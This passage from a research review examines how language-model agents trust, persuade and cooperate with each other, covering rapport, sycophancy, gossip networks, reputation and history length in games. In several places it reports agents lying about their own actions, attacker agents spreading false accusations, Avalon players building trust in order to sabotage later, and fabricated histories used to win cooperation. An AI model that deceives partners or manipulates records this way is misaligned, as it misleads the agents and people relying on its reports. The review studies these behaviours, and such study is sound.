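To check how general this is, Buyl and colleagues ranked the 24 variants by how much each raised each measure, then compared the rankings. A rank correlation of +1 means two rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated. The rankings from the two persuasion tasks were almost identical (0.88), and those from the three parts of the questionnaire agreed moderately well (0.34 to 0.64). But the 15 correlations between a part of the questionnaire and a measure of behaviour ranged from −0.54 to 0.13, and 14 of them were negative. The investment and persuasion rankings were not closely related either.

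Most of the negative correlations are too weak to distinguish from zero. With 24 variants, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.40 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Only two of the negative correlations are, both from the $1,000 games, where investment had a correlation of −0.54 with faith and −0.42 with predictability. The study is therefore good evidence that these questionnaire scores don't predict behaviour, but much weaker evidence that stated trust and behaviour move in opposite directions.

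The kind of treatment accounts for some of the −0.54 correlation. In the table, small talk raised faith but not investment at $1,000, while system prompts alone raised investment and hardly affected faith. The correlation is also across treatments rather than partners, so a model choosing between two partners might still report more trust in the one it relied on more.

The six scripts show the disagreement in more detail. Those in which the pair already know each other raised stated faith by 12 points on average, and those in which they only make conversation raised it by 6. For persuasion the order was reversed:

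| Scripts | Faith | Changed answers, disputed questions | Changed answers, politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast partners, gaming teammates, therapist and client | +12 | +10 | +2 |
| News, backgrounds, interests | +6 | +16 | +6 |

If the trustor changed its answers because it trusted a friend, closer relationships should have had a larger effect. The conversational scripts may have worked better because of the lines they give the trustor. In one script it says that it values a balanced view, and in another that exposure to many viewpoints shaped its perspective. The model may then be more likely to give way to a counterargument, because doing so is consistent with what it appears to have just said. Six scripts are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with friendship causing the persuasion.

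Models' ratings also conflict with their choices when they compare people with algorithms. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models to rate how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. All eight rated the human higher on average, by between 5 and 31 points out of 100. The models then saw ten past predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, with the actual outcomes, and were asked to bet $100 on the better predictor. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the algorithm was the better predictor in half the trials. The models bet on the algorithm more often in all six betting tasks, and about 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance or whether offenders would reoffend.

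In that experiment, the models saw a track record only when they were betting, so the gap between their ratings and their bets doesn't prove that they misreported their trust. It does show that a general rating may not predict a choice made with evidence at hand. The main results date from mid-2024 and cover models older than GPT-4o as well as some from that year.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, found a related gap in newer systems, though they studied opinions rather than trust. Two models from different companies debated a moral or safety question for ten rounds. Before and after the debate, the researchers asked each model for its view and tested which action it would take in a task where the action implied a view. GPT-5's stated views shifted in 55% of cases and its actions in 41%, compared with 25% and 40% for Claude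 Sonnet 4. Measuring only stated views would therefore have overstated the change in GPT-5's behaviour and understated the change in Claude's.

When one model tried to persuade the other, stated views changed in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. The three turns that Buyl and colleagues used may therefore be too few to show how a long acquaintance would affect a model's choices.

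### Trust or just more text

Buyl and colleagues compared friendly conversations with no conversation. They did not include a neutral conversation of equal length, such as three turns about converting units, so their results can't separate the effect of trust from the effect of having any earlier text.

Some results suggest that the friendliness itself mattered little. On the disputed questions, the eight styles of small talk raised the share of changed answers by 15.5 to 18.1 points, and compliments, humour and no guidance on style gave nearly the same result. However, all eight styles were friendly. Even the trustee with no guidance on style had instructions to build rapport and make small talk, so the narrow range could also mean that any amount of friendliness is enough.

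*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the missing comparison. The researchers had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then placed their conversations in the context of five models. Each model gave advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from online posts. Other readers had judged each poster to be in the wrong, and a reply counted as sycophantic if it did not hint that the person asking had done anything wrong. For comparison, the researchers also gave the models unrelated chats about facts and writing tasks, cut to the same length as each student's history.

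The unrelated chats made three of the models more sycophantic, in some cases by nearly as much as the students' own conversations did:

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no earlier text | Added by unrelated chats | Added by the student's own chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 points | +4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 points | +12 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 points | +25 points |

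So earlier text can make a model more agreeable even when it contains nothing about the other party. Subtracting these figures from the persuasion results would be wrong, though, because the students' histories averaged about 34,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), far more than three turns of small talk, and the users were people. Llama's figures are also less reliable than the others, because the researchers had to discard more than half of its unrelated chats after they led it to produce nonsense. An unrelated chat also isn't entirely neutral, since it shows an assistant repeatedly doing what a user asks, which might itself encourage agreement.

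A short profile of the user often had a larger effect than the full conversations. When Jain and colleagues condensed each student's history into a profile and told the model to personalise its replies, sycophancy rose by 45 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 in Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 12 and 2 points for the full history. They suspect that the instruction to personalise mattered more than the facts about the user. The system prompts in the trust experiment also combine a description of the other party with a hint about how to treat it, so the effects of the two are hard to separate there as well.

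### Sycophancy as a rival explanation

Buyl and colleagues suspect that the high stated trust comes mainly from sycophancy and, in the 2026 version of their paper, also from social cues. Having a third party ask about the partner in a separate request would remove some of the pressure to answer politely.

The variants that raised stated faith most were not the ones that raised persuasion most, with correlations of 0.13 for the disputed questions and −0.14 for the politicians. Sycophancy could still account for the persuasion results, since giving in to an argument can also please whoever makes it, but a single tendency to please should have raised both measures together. It should also have made DeepSeek-V3 more generous after a chat, but the model invested less from the larger budgets.

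Sycophancy may be several separate habits. Jain and colleagues found that models became more agreeable with almost any added context, but slanted political explanations towards a user's views only when they could infer those views from the context. If so, a model could flatter a partner on a questionnaire without being easier to persuade, and the weak correlations would rule out less than they seem to.

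A fairly simple experiment could distinguish trust from general agreeableness by having either the same partner or a newcomer deliver the same argument after the small talk. If the chat builds trust in the partner, the newcomer should persuade the model less often. If it only makes the model more agreeable, both should persuade it equally often. Buyl and colleagues did not include a newcomer. The distinction may not matter much for a model that has to give sound answers, since an adversary could exploit either effect by chatting first. It would matter to a developer deciding whether to warn the model about a particular partner or to limit how much earlier text of any kind it sees.

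### Other partners and newer models

Both sides always ran on the same model, so the results may not apply to teams of different models. The trustor read small talk in its own style and arguments written by a copy of itself, and such arguments may be unusually persuasive to it. Cassel and colleagues' finding that some models show more regard for their own family is another reason for caution. Geng and colleagues' debates between models from different companies show that persuasion doesn't depend on a shared model, but the debates didn't begin with small talk, so they can't show whether rapport between different models has the same effect.

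Nobody appears to have repeated the rapport experiment on newer models. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) covers six of them, but it measures trust by what an agent pays to verify its partner, not by how it responds to friendly talk. GPT-5.1 was the only one of Jain and colleagues' five models whose sycophancy did not change significantly with either the user's conversations or the user's profile. Yet GPT-5, released a few months earlier, changed its stated views more than any other model in the debates. Jain and colleagues used a long history unrelated to the question, while the debates used arguments about the question itself, so a model could easily resist the first and be swayed by the second. The rapport experiment combines unrelated talk with a direct argument, and we can't predict from either result how a current model would respond to that combination.

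## Promises from the partner and reports from others

A partner's promise to cooperate and a third agent's report of how the partner treated someone else are both relevant to the model's decision, unlike small talk about the partner's hobbies. The partner gains the most if the model believes its promise. A third agent may have nothing at stake, but the model then has to judge that agent's reliability as well as the partner's.

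### Why a promise can be worthless

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not change the payoffs and it binds nobody. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a self-interested player has good reason to ignore such messages. Player A scores more if B cooperates, whatever A plans to do, so A would promise to cooperate whether or not it meant to. Since honest and dishonest players would make the same promise, B learns nothing from it. Game theorists call the result a babbling equilibrium because the messages are no more informative than nonsense.

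The argument is weaker when the players meet again, since a player who breaks a promise can then lose future cooperation. People don't follow it closely even in games played only once. Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, cite experiments in which senders revealed more than the theory predicts. Receivers believed too much of what they heard in some experiments and too little in others. A model trained on human writing could have picked up any of these habits.

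### Messages and steadier play

Lore and Heydari tested four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma without knowing when the game would end. The prompt gave the payoffs but not the game's name, and placed the players in a neutral setting or one of five others, such as business or a team. In the version with messages, each player wrote a one-sentence message before every choice. The instructions told players that messages were not binding and advised them to treat their partner's messages with caution. Each model played 100 games with messages and 100 without in each setting.

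The researchers measured how stable the players' cooperation was, not how much they cooperated. They averaged the players' cooperation in each round, fitted a smooth curve to the ten averages, and calculated how far the averages typically lay from the curve. A low score means steady play, so a group that always defects and a group that always cooperates both score 0.

| Model | Score without messages, across settings | Score with messages | Settings where messages significantly steadied play |
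|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.04–0.41 | 0.00–0.06 | 5 of 6 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 0.19–0.37 | 0.02–0.08 | 6 of 6 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 0.01–0.07 | 0.01–0.03 | 3 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.01–0.10 | 0.00–0.05 | 3 of 6 |

In these main tests, messages never made play significantly less steady. Falcon and Gemma gained little because they were already steady.

But the unsteady play may not have been random. When Lore and Heydari set the randomness in the models' output to zero, Qwen and Granite scored 0.5236 without messages in 11 of their 12 settings. Under the same smoothing method, a group in which everyone cooperates in one round and defects in the next would score about 0.52. The players were probably alternating in step, which counts as unstable here but is easy to predict. With messages, the score fell to 0 in nine of those 11 settings, so the alternation had stopped there, but the score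 can't show whether the players had settled on cooperating or defecting.

Outside the main tests, messages sometimes made the models less steady. With randomness at zero, Falcon was perfectly steady in the "social" setting without messages, but its score rose to 0.43 with them. Gemma's score rose slightly in the same setting. One-word messages still steadied Qwen and Granite in most settings when they played in pairs. But in random networks of 50 agents, one-word messages made Qwen and Gemma less steady than silence did.

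In pairs, a single word could be enough to steady play, which suggests that the partner's promise may not have been the cause. A player that has just written "cooperate" has that word in its own context when it chooses, and it may act to be consistent with it. The scripted dialogues in the rapport experiment may have worked similarly. Like that experiment, this one had no comparison with irrelevant messages, so the effect of a promise can't be separated from the effect of writing anything at all.

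Lore and Heydari report neither how often the players cooperated nor how often they kept their promises. Measuring promise-keeping would require comparing each message with the move that followed it. Measuring the response to a broken promise would require comparing players' moves after a partner promises to cooperate and then defects with their moves after a partner defects without having promised anything. Stability scores include neither comparison, so they can't show whether a model should trust another model's promise.

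### Helping those who help others

When two agents will never meet again, neither can repay a kindness or punish a broken promise, so they can't rely on direct reciprocity. Cooperation can still survive through indirect reciprocity, in which A helps B because B helped C, but only if A finds out how B treated C.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, studied whether gossip can supply that information. In their main game, a donor can give up 1 point to give a recipient 5. No pair meets twice, and a donor in one turn is a recipient in its next.

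Suppose that everyone helps only agents with no reported defection. Let *c* be the cost of helping, *b* the benefit of being helped, and *γ* the discount factor, meaning that a point in the next round is worth *γ* points now. A donor who keeps helping pays *c*, receives *b* in the next round, pays *c* again in the one after, and so on. The total is worth

−*c* + *γb* − *γ*²*c* + … = (*γb* − *c*) / (1 − *γ*²).

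A donor who defects saves *c* but gets no more help, for a total of 0. Helping therefore does at least as well as defecting if *γ* is at least *c*/*b*, which is 0.2 in this game. Helping leaves the donor worse off if nobody else learns what the donor did. The same is true if everyone knows which round is the last, because cooperation then unravels backward from that round, as DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in the trust game.

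Gossip is also cheap talk, but the speaker has different incentives. A donor wants others to believe its promise whether or not it plans to keep it. A recipient describing a donor gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth, because other agents will judge the recipient by its own donations. Its lack of a motive to lie is therefore a fairly weak guarantee of honesty.

### Gossip between agents

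Zhu and colleagues call their system ALIGN, for Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network. After each donor's choice, the recipient picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a short message to a public log. Before choosing, donors consult the log and their own past experience. Groups of nine agents running on the same model played 36 rounds. In most conditions, the agents were first told that the game would go on indefinitely.

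The instructions described each agent as self-interested, rational and far-sighted. They didn't tell the agents to cooperate, but they did suggest using the log to judge whether others were trustworthy, so the agents didn't have to think of using reputation themselves. In the main tests, the instructions also explained how to look for an equilibrium.

The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs. Only in the second column do the incentives favour helping.

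| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, with *γ* cut from 0.99 to 0.1 | Gossip, with a known last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 52% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 24% | 54% |
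| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 96% |

DeepSeek in reasoning mode and o4-mini helped almost exactly when helping was in their own interest. GPT-4o Mini helped nearly always once there was gossip, even when a selfish agent should have stopped. The gossip seems to have acted as a cue to be nice rather than as an incentive. A developer who saw only the second column would think GPT-4o Mini and o4-mini behaved alike.

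The benefits partly carried over to other games. In a trust game with changing partners, DeepSeek in reasoning mode invested nothing without gossip and 70% of its holdings with it. Kimi-K2 invested nothing either way. In a simulated market where buyers could post reviews, DeepSeek's sellers supplied high-quality goods 99% of the time, up from 11% without reviews. GPT-4o Mini's sellers rarely did so with or without reviews.

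### How gossip copes with defectors and liars

Zhu and colleagues added an agent that never helped and never wrote messages, to see whether a group could exclude a defector. The others helped it less as the number of its interactions rose from 8 to 30. None of them could expel it, but each new donor had more reason to refuse as complaints about it accumulated.

A harder test added two attackers who praised each other, accused honest agents of defecting and never helped anyone. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the attackers. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents checking the gossip against their own experience. Since no pair meets twice, an agent can't punish the same attacker later, but it can use a bad experience to judge other messages. An agent that helped an attacker and is then accused by it of defecting knows that the attacker lies. An agent that received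 nothing from a highly praised donor has reason to doubt whoever praised that donor.

Agents also wrote false messages without anyone setting them up to. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite thanked a donor for cooperating when the donor had given nothing. Qwen3-235B accused a donor who had helped of defecting, in a message that stressed the importance of reliable feedback. These look more like errors than deliberate deception, but they would mislead a later donor reading the log just as much.

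The most worrying results come from a version in which donors could publish their own accounts of what they had just done. These accounts have the same weakness as promises, because a donor has an incentive to say it helped, whether or not it did.

| Model | Helped, with recipients' gossip only | Helped, when donors could also report | Donors' reports that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 100% | 100% | 100% |
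| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| Kimi-K2 | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 0% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |

The other three models helped in 71% to 92% of rounds and told the truth about 90% of the time. Zhu and colleagues correctly conclude that ALIGN still promotes cooperation in most models, but three of the eight now helped in fewer than a quarter of rounds. Llama helped 15% of the time and told the truth 15% of the time, as would happen if it always claimed to have helped. In a published extract, Qwen's reasoning predicted that the recipient would contradict its lie, but that later readers might not know which of the two to believe.

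These reports show that some models will lie about their conduct when they are instructed to maximise their own payoff and a lie appears to help. The reports don't measure promise-keeping, because they come after the choice. A model could describe its past moves honestly and still break a promise about future ones.

### Why a score can do worse than a sentence

Many classic models of reputation reduce an agent's past to a good or bad mark. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the written gossip with a 1 or a 0, most models cooperated much less, at least when nobody had told them what the digits meant. As a donor, for example, o4-mini reasoned that an unexplained signal couldn't secure it any future help, and kept its point. Telling all the agents that 1 was good and 0 was bad raised cooperation, but several models still cooperated less than they had with written gossip.

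Words have an advantage partly because the agents already share their meaning, so nobody has to explain to a language model that "selfish" is a criticism. A sentence can also give a reason. A simple score marks B down for refusing to help a known defector just as it would for refusing to help a generous agent. Donors may then refuse to help B, others may refuse to help those donors, and the bad marks spread. A recipient could prevent this by writing "B refused me because of my record", though a recipient with a bad record has little reason to be so candid.

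### Accurate records and little cooperation

Agents would not need gossip if they could all see an accurate record of their partner's past moves. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such records alongside other ways to support cooperation. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. The models played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players name prices and each gains by slightly undercutting the other. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points.

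In the repetition condition, the same players met again and saw their last three rounds together. In the reputation condition, partners changed every round, and each player saw its new partner's last three rounds with others. A second version of this condition also showed how those earlier partners had behaved. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so games lasted five rounds on average.

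The other two arrangements depend less on judging the partner. With mediation, a player can let a mediator choose for it by a public rule, for example to cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise. With contracts, players agree to transfer points depending on what each of them does, which in effect lets them make promises with a penalty for breaking them. If a defector in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier has to give its partner 3 points, defecting against a cooperator scores 2 instead of 5. Cooperating scores 3 whatever the partner does, so both players should cooperate. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them.

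The scores below run from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column shows what happened when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | Score with all models equally common | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own moves | 0.32 | not calculated |
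| Reputation, with earlier partners' moves too | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all of these arrangements except "none" can sustain full cooperation among selfish players, so the gap between repetition and reputation needs explaining. That gap is uncertain, though, because both averages have a margin of error of about 0.14. The two versions of reputation differ by even less, and that difference could be chance.

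Part of the problem began in the first round of the reputation condition, when all the models except Gemini defected 50% to 100% of the time in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. Those defections then appeared in the records that new partners read, and models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. A clean record did little to help, as models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. However, partners with no history appear only at the start of a game, before any general decline in cooperation.

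The models' written reasoning also differed across arrangements. GPT-5.2, which judged the other models' reasoning and its own, found uncertainty about the other players in 58% of the reasoning under reputation, more than under any other arrangement. Reciprocity came up occasionally under repetition but not under reputation. The models could see how their partners had treated others, but apparently did not consider this a reason to reward those partners.

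ALIGN produced much more cooperation with fallible gossip than CoopEval did with accurate records, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show that gossip works better. In ALIGN, the recipient of help gained five times what the helper gave up, all nine agents ran on the same model, and a future point was worth almost as much as a present one. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, the recipient gained only twice what the helper gave up, the models were mixed, and each round had a one in five chance of being the last. Nobody has shown what ALIGN's agents would do with accurate records, or what CoopEval's would do with gossip.

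### Reputations among identical agents

In both of those studies, the researchers built the reputation system, whereas Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, gave agents only their own notes from earlier games. Five GPT-5.1 agents played 50 games in a row of Avalon, a party game of hidden roles with three good players and two evil ones. In each round a leader proposes a team for a mission, everyone discusses it and votes, and an evil player on the team can secretly make the mission fail. One good player, Merlin, knows who is evil but has to hide that knowledge.

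After each game, the agents learned everyone's role and wrote comments about one another that they could read in later games. They referred to past games 105 times in their discussions. Their comments depended on the role a player had held. For example, they called one player, Bob, "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil. Since the agents knew the roles when they wrote the comments, this pattern may reflect hindsight more than any difference in how Bob played.

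Ellawela then counted the favourable words each player had received by game 20. In the remaining games, the two players with the most favourable words joined 46% more approved teams than the two with the fewest. The gap was 38% without the cases where players chose themselves.

This is a correlation within a single group of five, and it is unclear what the reputations could have reflected. The agents all ran on the same model, and chance decided who was evil in each game. A player that was good more often early on would have been described more favourably without being any more trustworthy in the next game. If so, the others were relying on a record with almost no predictive value. Some agents noticed the risk, including Bob, who warned in game 35 that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player was now evil.

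Some evil players also built a good record on purpose, letting early missions succeed and then sabotaging later ones. This strategy appeared in 9 of 12 games when the model had a medium or high reasoning setting. At the low setting, it appeared in none of the 6 games in the same test, but in 27 of 76 other games. The samples are small, but they are a reason not to read too much into a few rounds of good conduct, since the partner may be waiting for higher stakes.

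### First-hand records and second-hand reports

An agent that sees a partner's move knows what the partner did, though not why. With a report, there is also a chance that the witness is wrong or lying. Suppose a model thinks it equally likely that a partner cooperated or defected in some earlier game. If a witness that is right 80% of the time reports a defection, the probability of defection rises to 80%. A second, independent witness of the same quality reporting the same thing raises it to 94%. If the second witness is only repeating the first, the probability stays at 80%. If the two have agreed to accuse the partner whatever it did, the probability should stay at 50%.

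It is hard to tell from a public log whether reports are independent. In ALIGN, recipients read earlier messages before writing their own, so ten criticisms of a donor may provide much less evidence than ten separate observations. Someone who can plant the first report could exploit this.

A first-hand record is usually short and shows only how the partner treats one agent. A partner that expects to meet that agent again has a reason to behave well, while reports from agents it will never meet again may show how it acts without that reason. The CoopEval results can't show which kind of evidence models use better, because when games were repeated, a player could also reward or punish the same partner in the next round.

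The two kinds of evidence can also merge when an agent keeps notes. The Avalon players began each game with comments they had written earlier, but not the full transcripts those comments were based on. An agent that reads its own note calling Bob "subtle" can't look up the moves that led to that judgment, so in practice its memory of Bob is a report too.

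## How the length and content of the record change cooperation

A developer who has two agents work together repeatedly must decide how much of their shared past each one sees. Game theory gives a good reason to show them some of it, because an agent can't reward or punish conduct it doesn't know about. But in experiments with open models, agents with longer records often cooperated less.

### Why a record should help

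In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, let *T* (temptation) be the 5 points for defecting against a cooperator, *R* (reward) the 3 for mutual cooperation and *P* (punishment) the 1 for mutual defection. Suppose the same two players meet again after each round with probability *p*, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. A player who keeps cooperating can expect a total of

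*R* + *pR* + *p*²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − *p*).

A player who defects at once gets *T* in that round and *P* in every later one, for an expected total of

*T* + *pP* / (1 − *p*).

Cooperating does at least as well if

*p* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

With these payoffs, two selfish players can keep cooperating if their chance of meeting again is at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. If the chance is 99%, cooperating earns 300 points on average and defecting only 104.

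The threat of retaliation works only if the players can see what happened before. With no record, a defection now can't affect what the partner does later, so a selfish player should always defect. But a record of one round is enough to make retaliation permanent. If both players defect whenever either of them defected in the previous round, a single defection leads both to defect in every later round, because each round of defection triggers the next.

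The condition makes it possible for selfish players to keep cooperating but doesn't guarantee that they will. Permanent mutual defection is equally stable, because neither player gains by being the only one to cooperate.

### Cooperation as the record grows

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the history length, the number of past rounds a model can see when it chooses. They tested seven open models, ranging in size from Mistral 7B to GPT-OSS-120B. Copies of the same model played together, in threes for the public goods game and in pairs for the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma and a trust game. In this trust game, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, instead of one sending money and the other returning some.

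The models could see the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. Liu and colleagues told them that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, and asked them to maximise their long-run payoff. The models wrote out their reasoning before each choice. Liu and colleagues ran every combination three times, for up to 500 rounds. The games seem to have lasted the full 500, although a game with a real 1% chance of ending after each round would last 100 on average.

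The table shows average cooperation across the seven models, calculated from the published rates. The second column shows the result of the formula above for each game's payoffs.

| Game | Chance of another round needed | No record | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 20 rounds | 80 rounds | Models that declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.50 | 43% | 98% | 90% | 87% | 87% | 2 of 7 |
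| Public goods | 0.50 | 14% | 78% | 70% | 58% | 51% | 5 of 7 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.25 | 31% | 74% | 60% | 60% | 39% | 5 of 7 |
| Trust game | 0.63 | 4% | 58% | 52% | 33% | 23% | 6 of 7 |

Selfish players could sustain cooperation in all four games, since 0.99 is far above the threshold for each. With no record, the models mostly defected, as the theory predicts. Seeing one round was enough for all seven models to cooperate at least 99% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma.

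Longer records reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, an effect Liu and colleagues call the memory curse. As the history length rose from 2 to 80, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 92.1% to 20.6%, and Gemma 3 12B's in the trust game fell from 51.2% to 9.5%. Gemma's average payoff fell from 8.59 to 5.19 points a round in a game where two cooperators get 10 each and two defectors get 4. Mistral's cooperation in the trust game fell much less, from 37.8% to 34.8%.

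In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or above once the models could see at least two rounds, except that Qwen2.5-Coder dipped to 90% in the trust game. Even with the declines, average cooperation over all 28 combinations was higher with an 80-round record (50%) than with no record (23%), though lower than with two rounds (77%).

Much of the drop in cooperation occurred with short records. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 85% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma with three visible rounds and 36% with five. In the trust game, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 99% with five rounds to 15% with 20. Even a list of 20 results takes up very little of the text these models can process.

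Some of the averages combine games in which cooperation held with games in which it collapsed. In the traveler's dilemma with 40 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-120B's average cooperation rate was 34.2%, with a standard deviation of 46.6, which is consistent with the model cooperating throughout one run and hardly at all in the other two. Three runs are too few to estimate how often a game collapses. When Liu and colleagues reran GPT-OSS-20B in the public goods game with 80 visible rounds, it cooperated 21% of the time, compared with 5% in the main experiment.

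In seven of the ten stable combinations, the models cooperated at least 99.8% of the time, so the record contained almost no defections. Their stability is therefore little evidence that they can keep cooperating after defections. Llama 3.3 70B had a nearly defection-free record in three games, but in the trust game it cooperated only 51% of the time with two visible rounds and 7% with 80. Liu and colleagues argue that some stronger models override past defections, because these models mention defection in up to 90% of their reasoning and still cooperate. However, a model can mention defection as a possibility without having seen any. Qwen2.5-Coder is better evidence for their view, because its record in the public goods game included some defections and it still cooperated at least 97% of the time.

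All seven models are open, and none is among the strongest available in 2026. The newer models in CoopEval had a record of only three past rounds, so we don't know whether a longer record would have made them cooperate less.

### Length or content

A longer record makes the prompt longer and can also contain more past defections. To separate these two effects, Liu and colleagues kept the trust-game record at 80 rounds and left the most recent rounds unchanged, but replaced the older ones with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. An attacker could use the same method to win cooperation it hadn't earned.

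| Model | Only 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 78 invented, 2 real | 40 invented, 40 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 51.2% | 9.5% | 84.0% | 10.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 3.4% | 36.3% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.8% | 6.9% | 97.4% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.0% | 2.2% | 87.9% | 11.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8% | 34.8% | 45.4% | 28.5% |

The prompt was equally long in the last three columns, so length alone can't explain the low cooperation with 80 real rounds. The model sees the same number of real rounds in the first and third columns, but all five models cooperated more when 78 cooperative rounds came before them. A long record of cooperation evidently increases cooperation, and a longer record reduced it only when the models had produced that record themselves.

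It is less clear why the invented rounds worked. They removed defections and added examples of cooperation, and either change could have raised the cooperation rate. A model might have inferred that its partner was reliable, or it might have only continued the pattern in the text. The invented rounds were also always the oldest, so the last column can't show whether 40 real rounds reduced cooperation because there were many of them or because they were recent.

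A further test in the traveler's dilemma partly separates these effects. The invented part of the record mixed fully cooperative rounds with fully defecting ones, in proportions meant to match the original play. When only two real rounds remained in the record, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3% of the time after the mixed record and 42% after the purely cooperative one. Mistral cooperated 29% and 52% of the time, respectively. Gemma cooperated 94% of the time with the mixed record but 35% when all 80 rounds were real, so the presence of defections doesn't fully explain its decline in cooperation.

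### Long memories paired with short ones

When both players see a record of 80 rounds and cooperation collapses, it is hard to tell which player caused it, so Liu and colleagues had an agent that saw two rounds play one that saw 80. In the trust game, the agent with the longer record cooperated 10 to 28 percentage points less in all five models tested. Gemma cooperated 38% of the time with the short record and 18% with the long one.

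However, the two players in this trust game have different payoffs. Under the published rules, they earn 20 points together whenever one of them cooperates and 8 whenever that same player defects, whatever the other does. Gemma's average of 8.59 points with two visible rounds implies that it cooperated about 77% of the time in one role and 26% in the other. That difference is larger than any Liu and colleagues found between long and short records. They always gave the short record to player 1, so the trust game can't separate the effect of memory from that of role.

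The public goods game is a better test because all three players have the same payoffs. These are the results when one agent saw two rounds and the other two saw 80:

| Model | Cooperation with the short record | Cooperation with the long record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.7% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.6% | 48.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.9% | 58.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90.7% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.9% | 100.0% |

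The longer record clearly made GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral agents less cooperative with the same partners in the same game. It made little or no difference to the other models. Liu and colleagues also describe distrust spreading from agents with long memories to the rest of the group. The GPT-OSS-20B results fit that description, since group cooperation fell from 47% to 28% when one of three agents got the long record. But in Llama 4 Scout groups, cooperation rose from 83% to 89% with one long-record agent and to 90% with two, then fell to 46% with all three.

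### What the models wrote before choosing

Liu and colleagues counted words in the models' reasoning to see whether longer records made the models more suspicious. Words such as "betray", "risk" and "exploit" were about as common with 80 visible rounds as with two. Words such as "trust", "mutual" and "sustain" became rarer in all five models they analyzed, falling by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B. This suggests that the main change was a decline in how much the models discussed shared gains, rather than a growing fear of their partners.

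A second count compared forward-looking terms ("future", "reputation", "mutual benefit") with terms about caution and past patterns. With 80 visible rounds, forward-looking terms made up 50% of the matched terms in the stable combinations and 34% in the declining ones.

Neither count can show that a way of thinking caused the choice. A model that is about to cooperate will naturally write about cooperation, and several phrases on the forward-looking list, such as those for maintaining or continuing cooperation, nearly describe the choice. The other list includes "consistently" and "pattern", so a model adds to the count for caution when it writes that both players have consistently cooperated.

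Training a model to reason differently is a more direct test. Liu and colleagues collected reasoning from public goods games and had Llama 3.3 70B score it for how forward-looking, coherent and specific it was. They used the 1,751 best examples to train a small add-on to Mistral 7B, the only model besides GPT-OSS-20B that had declined in all four games. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation changed as follows:

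| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% |
| Public goods | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |
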